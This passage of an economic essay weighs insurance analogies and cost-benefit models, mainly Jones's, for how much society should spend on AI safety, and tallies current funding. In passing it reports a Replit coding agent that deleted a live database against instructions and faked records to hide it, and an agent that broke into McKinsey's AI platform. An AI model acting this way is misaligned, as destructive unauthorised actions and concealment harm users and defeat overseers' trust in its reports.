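Trout cites a 1992 NRC study of actual events as confirmation that the insurers' estimate was closer. Later experience is harder to interpret. US reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1981. A rate of 1 in 400 per reactor-year would have produced about ten very large accidents, but no US power reactor has had a meltdown in that time. But Trout reports that critical safety incidents also fell by more than a factor of ten, partly because of the insurers. The 1 in 400 estimate may therefore have been good for 1981 but soon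 out of date.

The insurers were also pricing only a small part of the danger. Their liability cover stopped at $160 million, while the worst accidents in the Reactor Safety Study caused $14 billion of property damage. Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that the public had "only the illusion of coverage", and that utilities should set up their own compensation fund if insurers would not offer more. Chernick and colleagues calculated that a total loss on one plant's property and liability policies would have cost the insurers $460 million, half of it reinsured abroad. The other half was about 4% of the 1980 profits of the US insurers they examined, so those companies could have survived even if they had badly misjudged the probability.

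Private insurers still carry only a small share of the liability for a nuclear accident. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*, plant owners now buy $500 million of private liability cover for each site, and the total available after an accident is more than $16 billion. The owners of other reactors would have to contribute nearly all the rest afterwards, and the government backs losses above that total.

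### Terrorism before and after 2001

Before September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost, even though earlier attacks had caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism, and others raised their prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Bank loans often required terrorism insurance, so construction projects and airlines came to a halt until the government began sharing the risk.

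The chance of an attack can't have risen 275-fold in a few weeks. Insurers had overlooked the danger and then noticed it. Zero was a bad estimate of the risk, and the later price may have been too, because it also reflected how much money the insurers had just lost.

### The AI insurance market

Trout and colleagues worry that insurers are repeating this mistake with AI. They report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from cyber, professional and general policies that insurers had priced without considering it. Nearly half the underwriters in a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

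Claims are starting to change this. US consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, up 140% from 2024, and many insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary policies. Specialists such as Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer are trying to provide that cover instead. They seem to have willing customers, since more than two-thirds of the business leaders in another survey said they would pay at least 10% more for dedicated cover.

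The largest developers can't get as much cover as they need. Trout wrote in January 2026 that insurers were reluctant to cover the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against OpenAI and Anthropic. The Financial Times had reported a few months earlier that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. That is far less than the amounts claimed, and one person familiar with the policy put the cover much lower.

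Trout and colleagues think private insurers could probably handle an AI catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but would offer almost no coverage above $50 billion. Tran (2026) similarly argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that private insurance works best where victims and losses are easy to identify, as with a chatbot that gives bad advice. For something like a reactor accident, the state often has to act as reinsurer of last resort.

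Several proposals would raise the limit. AI developers could form a mutual that insures them against each other's disasters and inspects their precautions. Catastrophe bonds could bring in outside investors, but the investors have to put up the whole sum in advance, which makes the cover expensive. Such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance. A government could promise to pay losses above some threshold and demand safety measures in return. Without such demands, the promise encourages recklessness, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the US terrorism scheme has had this effect.

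All of these proposals depend on people surviving the disaster. Trout and colleagues accept that "no institution can insure extinction risks", but hope that insuring related dangers would help to control the risk of extinction.

### What AI accidents add to the record

The record of smaller AI accidents is growing. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. A coding agent at the software company Replit had been told to change nothing, but it deleted a live database and then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. An autonomous agent broke into an internal AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey and within two hours could rewrite the platform's instructions. By 2026 families were also suing AI companies over deaths.

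Trout's company compared an index of such incidents with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use multiplied by 4.5 each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The most serious incidents also became worse. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, but an insurer could use records like these to begin pricing the risk of refund errors and deleted databases.

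An insurer could not use records of smaller AI accidents to price extinction. Suppose AI accidents costing at least $10 million happen 100 times a year, and the insurer wants to estimate the chance of one costing $100 trillion, about a year of world output. Assume that each tenfold increase in cost makes accidents rarer by a constant factor, a pattern that fits many kinds of disaster. The estimate then depends on how many of the 100 accidents cost at least $100 million.

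| Accidents a year costing at least $100 million | Implied annual chance of a $100 trillion loss |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 780 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 61 million |

An insurer with a few years of data could easily confuse these cases, even though the chances they imply differ by a factor of almost 80,000. The pattern also may not extend to extinction, which would probably require a system that could defeat every attempt to stop it. Accidents with systems that people can switch off don't show how often that would happen.

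The accidents are better evidence about single steps towards a disaster. For example, the Replit agent disobeyed an instruction and hid what it had done, which shows that AI systems can do this outside a laboratory. Nuclear engineers can combine the probabilities of such steps because they know most of the parts of a reactor and how often each one fails. Nobody has a comparable list of what could fail, and how often, for an AI catastrophe.

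### Do insurers prevent losses?

Fire insurers have a reason to prevent fires, since they keep the premiums they don't pay out in claims. In eighteenth-century Philadelphia, they encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. In 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with electrical fires. The laboratory tested electrical equipment and certified what was safe. Insurers came to require its mark for cover, and governments later wrote the mark into law.

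An insurer may have more reason than a homeowner to prevent fires, because a company that insures the whole street also gains when one house's fireproof walls protect the houses next door.

Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes cars and publishes ratings. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from the late 1990s, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted. They also mention the 90% fall in US road deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but this is much weaker evidence because roads, medicine and traffic laws improved as well.

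Anaesthesia is another good case. After premiums rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to pool confidential claims and study what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting advice paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment also improved in those years, so the project wasn't the only cause, but Trout and colleagues report that many people consider it a major one.

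Insurance therefore sometimes prevents losses, even though the policy itself only pays for them. In most of these cases, however, insurers learned what to prevent by studying past losses. They could do the same for ordinary AI accidents, but for extinction they would have to work from tests and near misses, as safety researchers already do.

### Would insurance make AI companies more careful?

Trout argues that an insurer can outweigh moral hazard by inspecting the company, setting conditions and paying for research. This is most likely when the company was already taking too little care. He thinks frontier AI developers take too little care because they are racing each other, could not pay for a big enough disaster, and have to share the benefits of their safety research with rivals who can copy it. He also suspects that the developer most willing to race ahead is the one that most underestimates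 the danger.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), written before the debate turned to AI, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz found that insurers often have good reasons not to try to reduce their customers' risks. Monitoring customers is expensive. An insurer that pays for safety research helps its competitors as much as itself. An insurer that gives strict advice may lose customers, and it may be sued if the advice is bad.

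In 2025 Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, applied similar doubts to AI. They think liability insurers are unlikely to charge AI companies less for being safer, and their main evidence is cyber insurance. An insurer that covers lawsuits can save money by making its customer harder to sue. After some cyberattacks, insurers brought in lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the policyholder, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. Withholding the findings also makes the next attack more likely to succeed.

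Trout concedes much of this. He would deal with the secrecy by requiring companies to disclose serious incidents and by holding developers liable for certain catastrophes even if they weren't negligent. He argues that the obstacles Abraham and Schwarcz describe come mostly from competition between insurers. If developers had to buy catastrophe cover from a single pool or mutual, the insurer could pay for research without helping a rival and insist on precautions without losing the customer. Nuclear insurance works roughly this way. Members of one nuclear mutual must also belong to an industry body that inspects plants. When one utility ignored that body's warnings, the body took them to the utility's board and helped to remove its senior executives.

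The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Trout doesn't expect the present market to produce such an insurer without government help, and he reports that even the sceptics accept that mutuals can regulate their members. Schwarcz and Wolff have the better case about AI insurance as companies buy it today. Trout's plan might work, but its main precedent is nuclear power, which also has a powerful public regulator, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement in nuclear safety came from insurance.

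He also argues that crude pricing would still help. If premiums rose with the size of a developer's business, developers would at least pay something for the danger as they grew. This would discourage growth but do little for safety research, because a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

### Acting on a range

The strongest version of the objection about missing records comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers usually count similar past cases, but no past case is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard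 as too close to guesswork for governments to rely on.

They add that a good record on other questions doesn't help much, because skill at forecasting very rare events is almost impossible to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 20 disasters whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. Probably none of them will happen, and the forecaster will look sensible despite overestimating each chance by a factor of 100.

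A buyer who is sure only that the chance of a loss lies within some range can still act if the purchase is worthwhile at both ends of it. Chernick and colleagues used such a range to estimate the cost of insuring a reactor for $1 billion against an accident that closed it permanently. With chances from 1 in 800 to 1 in 200, the expected cost was between $1.1 million and $4.9 million a year. Even the higher figure was a small part of the cost of running a reactor, so a utility could decide to join the insurance scheme without settling which estimate was right.

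The nuclear case supports the reply in another way. The government's estimate came from a long, detailed study, and the insurers' premiums implied a risk about 50 times as high. The insurers were right to charge for the danger without waiting for the experts to agree.

But the insurers had advantages that a buyer of AI safety lacks. They had already seen a serious accident, could inspect dozens of similar machines, had capped their losses and could change their prices every year. The consultants' highest and lowest estimates also differed by less than a factor of four. Estimates for AI vary far more. The median researcher's 10% is about 26 times the 0.38% forecast behind the proposal for apocalypse insurance, and a million times the 1 in 10 million suggested by the commenter on Chappell's essay. A safety programme could easily be well worth its price at the highest of these estimates but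 not at the lowest.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who derives an exact budget from a single probability. It is a weaker reason to spend nothing, because a government that spends nothing is also relying on a guess that the danger is too small to be worth the money. They are mainly concerned about policies that restrict what people may do, and they favour measures that would be useful even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Some safety work fits that description. For example, research that stops an agent from deleting a company's database and hiding the evidence would help the company whatever the chance of extinction.

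## How much would a careful buyer pay?

The household in the worked example could calculate its $804 limit from its wealth, the size of the loss and the chance of a fire. To set a limit for AI safety spending, a society also has to estimate how much danger each dollar removes. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, combined all four factors in the 2025 paper that supplied Leigh's figures. In his main example, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on AI safety. He assumes a level of effectiveness that nobody has measured, and his calculation also appears to count only a tenth of the cost.

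### One person and one danger

Jones reduces society to one typical person who faces a single danger at the end of a period of several years.

1. During the period, the person divides an income of y between consumption, c, and safety spending, x.
2. At the end, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises.
3. If the person survives, the rest of their life is worth V in utility. A discount factor, β, reduces this a little because it comes later.
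4. The person chooses x to make u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V as large as possible.

The person is selfish, so they place no value on later generations. As in the earlier survival formula, the money improves their chance of living rather than buying a payout.

An extra dollar of safety spending costs the person the utility of a dollar of consumption, u'(c). In return the risk falls by −δ'(x), and each unit of that fall is worth βV. The person should keep spending until the cost and the gain are equal:

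u'(c) = −δ'(x) × β × V

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u'(c) turns this into a formula for the share of income, s, that should go on safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The remaining risk is δ, and v is the value of the person's future divided by a year's consumption.

Jones suggests cautious values for all three. He supposes that 1% more spending would cut a 1% risk to 0.9999%, which makes η 0.01. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. Multiplying the three values gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or roughly 1.8% of GDP. In January 2025 Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal", but by March he had softened that to "could be optimal".

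### From 1.8% to 15.8%

The rough figure takes effectiveness as given, although safety spending probably achieves less as researchers finish the easier work. In the full model, Jones splits the initial risk, δ0, into a part that money can remove and a part that it can't:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × e^(−ax)

φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and a = −T × ln(1 − ξ) measures how quickly spending removes it. T is the length of the period in years, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate.

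In Jones's main example, the initial risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and the danger arrives in ten years. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He values each life at $10 million today, but a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 when the danger arrives. Jones therefore uses $7.5 million, which after discounting is about 120 times a year's consumption.

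With these inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if it is 2%. As technology improves, the share rises and then falls. It is 7.2% if a year's GDP would eliminate a fifth of the removable risk and 15.8% if it would eliminate half. It drops to 12.5% if a year's GDP would eliminate four-fifths, because reducing the risk then takes less money.

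Since most of these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%.

That average depends on the ranges he chose. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. It is a summary of his assumptions, not an estimate with a margin of error.

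The 15.8% and 8.3% figures appear in both the January 2025 draft and the March version. In the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones still argues that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports the same average of slightly over 8% and quotes Jones as saying he can't give the exact number but it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

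### When the answer is zero

If even the first dollar costs more than it is worth, the person should spend nothing. In Jones's model that happens when

a × φ × δ0 × βV / u'(y) < 1

Jones simplifies a to ξ × T, which is 0.5 × 10 = 5 in the main example. The other terms multiply to about 0.6, because removing half of a 1% risk is worth 60% of a year's consumption. Multiplying 5 by 0.6 gives 3, so the first dollar spent brings $3 of benefit.

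Spending would stop being worthwhile only if the risk were three times smaller, about 0.33%. The simplification slightly understates the effect of the first dollars. With the exact logarithm, a is 6.9 and the threshold falls to about 0.24%.

The 0.38% forecast behind the proposal for apocalypse insurance is above both thresholds, but it covers the years to 2100. If the risk is spread evenly over that time, it is only about 0.05% per decade, and the model gives zero spending.

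If spending is five times less effective, so that a year's GDP would eliminate a tenth of the removable risk, the threshold rises to about 1.7% by the simplified formula and 1.6% by the exact one. If spending is as effective as Jones assumes but only a tenth of the risk is removable, the exact threshold is about 1.2%. Either change alone is enough to reduce optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

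### Adding up ten years of payments

A careful buyer would check the total bill. Jones puts GDP per person at about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of that a year for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. In his example, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and at $10 million a life, that half a percentage point is worth $50,000. The spending he recommends removes a third of a point, worth about $33,000, so each person would pay about four times what the extra safety is worth.

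The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones takes one unit of income to be a year's consumption when he sets the value of life at 180, but the income of the whole ten-year period when he sets the effectiveness of spending. A year's GDP is then only a tenth of a unit, so the model includes the full benefit but only one of the ten years of payments.

Charging for all ten years means dividing the value of life in the condition above by ten. The exact product for the main example then falls from about 4.2 to 0.42, so the first dollar spent is worth less than half its cost and the best amount to spend is zero. The table shows other cases. Jones reports the first four shares in the middle column, and the rest come from solving his equation with his other inputs unchanged.

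| Initial risk | Share of GDP a year, as Jones calculates it | Share with all ten years charged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 1%, with some weight on future people | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

The risk needed to justify any spending rises tenfold, to about 2.4%. If spending is five times less effective, it rises to about 16%, above the median answer in the survey of AI researchers. The rough spending figure falls from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year. Most of the 10 million simulations would probably give zero spending as well, since none in the main set had a risk above 2%.

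The correction doesn't affect Jones's simple opening argument that a person should pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. But this assumes the money would remove the whole risk with certainty, which no available measure can do.

The comparison with Covid-19 that prompted the paper has a similar limit. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Jones suggests that a danger at least as large deserves a comparable effort. But the pandemic was short, and paying 4% every year for a decade is a much larger sacrifice. Jones also concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

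### The price of complete safety

Other economists have reached much higher figures. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner estimate what share of consumption people would give up, every year for ever, to replace a future in which AI might wipe out humanity with one in which it certainly won't. If utility is logarithmic, the discount rate is 3% and the economy grows by 30% a year once AI runs it, people would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and 92% to avoid certain extinction a century from now.

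These figures are upper limits, like the household's $804, not proposed budgets. The calculation assumes that the money buys complete safety, so it doesn't account for how effective the spending is. Someone who would pay 87.5% of their consumption for guaranteed safety should still pay nothing for research that doesn't work.

The amounts are also high because survivors are assumed to have a very valuable future. The 87.5% implies that this future is worth about 690 years of present consumption, compared with 180 in Jones's model. Nearly half of that value comes from the assumed growth. The rest depends on the level of consumption at which life would be no better than death, which the results imply is about 1/47,000 of today's level, or roughly a dollar a year. If that level were 1/47 of today's, the 87.5% would fall to 75%. If growth were also 5% instead of 30%, it would fall to 42%. That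 is still a huge sacrifice, but the answer depends heavily on untested assumptions about the future.

Growiec and Prettner add that people would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even at the very low risk expected by Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts the danger. This is misleading because the calculation uses about 200 times the risk that LeCun expects. It assumes that AI has already taken over, with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance fifty years later, or about 2% in total. LeCun's estimate is below 0.01% because he thinks such a takeover is very unlikely.

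### Do the large figures depend on future generations?

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis, even without counting trillions of unborn people, already shows governments should spend much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, also want governments to do far more. But Shulman and Thornley think one prominent longtermist argument goes too far. It implies that humanity should reduce the risk of existential catastrophe even if people alive now must make extreme sacrifices, and a democratic government can't base its policy on that.

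Jones's model illustrates this problem. In one version, he gives some weight to a future population as large as today's and counts each future life as worth twice an average American's remaining years. With the cost of all ten years of spending included, this raises the best level of spending at a 1% risk from zero to 4.9% of GDP. If the future population were a thousand times as large, the best level would be 68%, and most voters would refuse to live on the remaining third.

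With the effectiveness that Jones assumes, the safety of people alive today doesn't justify the spending on its own if the risk is 1%, but it does by a wide margin if the risk is 5%. Shulman and Thornley are right that the argument can work without longtermism, but for AI that depends on the size of the risk and how much the spending reduces it.

### Several catastrophes at once

AI is not the only possible catastrophe, and a government can't decide on each one separately and then add up the costs. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck examined this problem in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), which Jones cites. The person from the earlier table illustrates it. They had $2 million in lifetime resources and would pay $787,000 to remove a 10% risk of extinction.

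Suppose this person faces two such risks, one from AI and one from engineered pandemics, and can buy a programme to remove either for $700,000. Each programme is worth buying by itself. Together they cost $1.4 million, but the person would pay at most about $1.23 million to remove both risks, so they should buy one programme and accept the other risk. The second programme is as useful as the first, but after paying $700,000 the person can't spare as much for it.

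The other dangers also reduce what the person gains from AI safety. If there were a 20% chance that a pandemic would kill everyone soon afterwards, surviving the AI risk would be worth about 20% less. Jones can include this in his discount factor, and he expects the effect to be small because he thinks the other risks are small.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) take this reasoning further and argue that fear of extinction can weaken the incentive to prevent it. People value the future less when they may not live to see it. A purely selfish person therefore discounts the future at a rate of roughly m + M, where m is their own yearly chance of death and M is the yearly chance of human extinction. People who care about their descendants can partly offset m, because births replace deaths, and for a family line of constant size m drops out. But M always remains, since no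 descendants survive extinction. People who come to think extinction more likely therefore discount the future more and have less reason to invest in it.

Cutting the yearly chance of extinction by a fixed amount adds more expected years when the chance is low to begin with. If the chance is 1% every year, humanity can expect about 100 more years, and cutting the chance to 0.5% adds another 100. If the chance is 10% every year, the same half-point cut adds only about six months, though halving the chance to 5% would add ten years.

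In Jones's model the danger comes only once, so cutting the risk by half a percentage point is worth about as much when the risk is high as when it is low. When the risk is higher, there is also usually more of it for spending to remove. The paradox therefore applies mainly to dangers that return every year and that spending can barely reduce. Growiec and Prettner suggest the paradox helps explain why governments spend so little on catastrophes, but they base this on theory, not evidence about how governments decide.

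### Is extinction the sum of individual deaths?

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly against the danger, but she objects to the figure of $10 million per life. US agencies apply that figure to risks such as car and aeroplane accidents, which kill some people and leave everyone else alive. To use it for extinction, Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of losing each person separately. For 340 million Americans, that sum is $3,400 trillion.

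People might not accept that sum. Chevalier notes that philosophers disagree about whether extinction would be bad, and she calculates that US spending on asteroid defence implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life. If society valued survival at a tenth of the usual figure, the threshold for spending on AI safety would be ten times as high.

But a low budget is weak evidence of what people value. Chevalier herself suggests that the public may find small probabilities hard to judge. The sum could also be too low, since it leaves out how much parents value their children's survival and the loss of everyone who would have been born later. Her objection makes the value of preventing extinction more uncertain in both directions.

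She also asks who would pay. Someone who stayed at home during the pandemic reduced their own risk more than their neighbour's, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that makes AI safer protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Worse, if the United States restrained its own developers, other countries might take more risks to get ahead.

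This affects the calculation even for a government that cares only about its own citizens. If Jones's figure for effectiveness refers to the whole world's spending, a country with a quarter of world income, paying alone, would get a quarter of the effect from the same share of its GDP. If the cost of all ten years is counted, that country should spend nothing unless the risk is nearly 10%. An agreement to share the cost could therefore strengthen the case for spending as much as better research would.

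### What the model leaves out

Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, calls the paper "admirably bold" but doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development. Most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how developers build it. A six-month delay for testing, for example, may require little spending on researchers' salaries but do a great deal of harm by postponing medicines. That harm is missing from Jones's model, in which income is the same however much people spend on safety.

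In an earlier paper, which Jones summarises in slides from August 2025, Jones asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept for growth of 10% a year. With logarithmic utility the answer is 33%. It falls to 2% or less with greater risk aversion, because extra consumption matters little to people who are already rich. If AI also halved death rates, even very cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%, since they would be accepting one risk of death to reduce another. Measures that slow AI down could therefore lead to more deaths, and a buyer should count these as well as the money spent.

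Lashkari also suggests that people may dislike not knowing the odds. A buyer with this attitude prepares for the highest credible risk. If the credible risks run from 1% to 10%, the buyer acts as though the risk were 10% and, with all ten years charged, spends 15.8% of GDP. But the effectiveness of spending is also unknown, so caution can lower the budget too. A buyer who prepares for the worst on both counts assumes a 10% risk and spending one-fifth as effective as Jones supposes, and then spends nothing.

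Another limitation is that the person in Jones's model decides once and never learns anything. A real government could spend for two years, then raise or cut the budget based on what researchers had found. Lashkari also notes that some AI catastrophes, such as a permanent concentration of political power, might not kill anyone, and a value per life can't be used to price those.

Neither Chevalier nor Lashkari mentions the missing nine years of payments. The corrected figures are therefore not an accepted revision of the paper, although anyone can check the arithmetic.

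### Measurements and guesses

The inputs to Jones's model look equally precise on paper, but they come from very different kinds of evidence.

| Input | Main example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | $56,000 a year | Measured |
| Value of a life | $10 million | US policy, for small everyday risks |
| Value of an extra dollar | Falls with the square of consumption | Studies that disagree |
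| Discount rate | 1% a year | Chosen |
| Extinction risk | 1% | Judgement |
| Time until the danger | 10 years | Guess |
| Removable share of the risk | Half | Guess |
| Effect of spending a year's GDP | Eliminates half of the removable part | Guess |

The first three inputs have some data behind them, and errors in them have limited effects. Lashkari cites evidence that the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly as consumption rises than Jones assumes. If that value were inversely proportional to consumption, the best share of GDP to spend on safety at a 5% risk would rise only from 8.3% to 9.4%. Valuing each life at $5 million would halve the benefit of every dollar spent on safety. Halving the risk would do the same, but estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of two, for reasons covered in the discussion of insurers.

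The last two rows are the weakest because Jones offers no study, past programme or expert survey to support them. He takes a middle value for each and then lets the simulations range from almost useless to almost perfect. That is a reasonable way to explore a model, but a government can't use it to set a budget. The last row is also hard to interpret, since nobody has spent a year's GDP on a single research problem, and the effect of the first billion dollars may be far from proportional to the effect of $31 trillion.

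### Does "modest" survive?

Jones's model almost never produces the small payment for AI safety that the comparison with home insurance suggests. Of the 10 million simulations, a third gave a payment of zero, and nearly two-thirds gave at least 1% of GDP, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year. Fewer than 2% gave a positive payment below 1% of GDP.

Part of the reason is that Jones assumes the second billion dollars is almost as effective as the first, so in his model, if any spending is worthwhile, a great deal of it is. Real research may not work like that. If some useful tests and safeguards are cheap, a government should pay for those even if a vast programme would be a waste.

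The rough formula behind the 1.8% allows for this by assuming that each 1% increase in spending has the same proportional effect, which makes the earliest dollars the most effective. When it counts the cost of all ten years of spending, it gives 0.18% of GDP, a share of income that a household would consider a modest bill. For the United States, that is about $56 billion a year.

The recommended spending rises quickly with the risk. At the surveyed researchers' lower median of 5%, and with the effectiveness that Jones assumes, people who care only about themselves should spend 8.3% of GDP a year. If spending is one-fifth as effective, they should spend nothing. A buyer who thinks these two cases are equally likely should spend about 2.4%, or roughly $750 billion a year for the United States. No household pays fire premiums on that scale, but a household with a 5% chance of losing everything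 within ten years would not consider the danger remote.

Jones ended his August 2025 slides with a much smaller figure, saying it was "straightforward" to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. His example doesn't justify even that much once it includes the full cost. A 5% risk would justify it, and a lower risk might too if the cheapest work is very effective.

The insurance comparison therefore doesn't show that the payment should be modest. A small budget makes sense if the risk is low and some of the work is cheap and useful. It also makes sense as a way to find out whether safety work is effective, which is the largest unknown in the calculation. But a government that starts small for that reason has to be willing to spend far more if the work succeeds, and to stop funding methods that fail.

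## Is present spending a modest premium?

Nobody keeps a complete account of what society spends on AI safety, so it is hard to judge whether it already pays a modest premium. Published figures from governments and philanthropists suggest that their spending totals roughly $1.9 billion for 2026. AI developers spend an unknown amount on top of that.

### What governments and donors pay

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded public body for testing advanced models. It received £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That appears to be several years' funding, since its annual budget is about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

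The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far less. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress would give it $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million.

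Most of the publicly reported funding comes from philanthropists. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, gives these figures for the larger funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
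| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Four smaller funders | $16 million | $50 million |
| Total | about $540 million | about $1.8 billion |

According to the bulletin, many of its numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The Longview figure for 2026 is double the figure for the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation figure of $250 million is even less certain. The foundation, a nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion over a year, and the $250 million is a guess at how much of that will go to AI safety. The programme also covers health research, jobs and children's mental health, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 the foundation gave away only $7.6 million, including about $2 million for two AI safety grants, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor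 Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

Estimates for past years disagree too. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) put global spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, but Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it alone committed $168 million that year. For 2025 it reports $351 million, about $50 million less than the bulletin does. These figures are commitments, and a grant that Coefficient approves this year may pay for three years of work, so researchers will probably spend less in 2026 than the table suggests.

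### What developers do not disclose

No leading developer appears to publish what it spends on safety, and outsiders have no good substitute for that figure. *How much of AI labs research is safety* counts the companies' publications instead, but acknowledges that the link between that count and real effort is doubtful. A company that published its safety research and kept its product research secret would seem to devote more of its research to safety than it did.

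Even with full accounts, someone would have to decide which spending to count. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help the operators of essential US services defend themselves against cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the help will consist of AI tools, training and technical aid. Counting the whole sum would raise the published total by more than half. The commitment may well reduce the harm from AI-enabled attacks, but it also introduces new users to OpenAI's products, and tools priced at $1 million may cost OpenAI much less to supply. The same doubt applies to the £200 million of AI model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered to a new British biosecurity laboratory.

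Some costs of safety would not appear in a safety budget. A developer that holds back a model for three months of testing may lose far more in sales than it pays the testers.

### Half a per cent of what?

The published total for safety spending, $1.9 billion, looks small beside investment in AI. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. The safety total is about 0.26% of that.

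A household pays a higher rate, typically about $2,000 a year on a $400,000 house, or 0.5% of its value. The various US averages, from $1,600 to $2,829, give rates between 0.4% and 0.7% for the same house. How much spending a 0.5% rate would imply for AI depends on what the money is supposed to insure. The last column of the table converts present safety spending into the equivalent yearly premium on a $400,000 house.

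| What society insures | Value | 0.5% of the value | Present spending, as a bill for the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned investment by four companies | $725 billion | $3.6 billion | $1,050 |
| One year of US GDP | $31 trillion | $155 billion | $25 |
| 340 million American lives at $10 million each | $3,400 trillion | $17 trillion | 22 cents |

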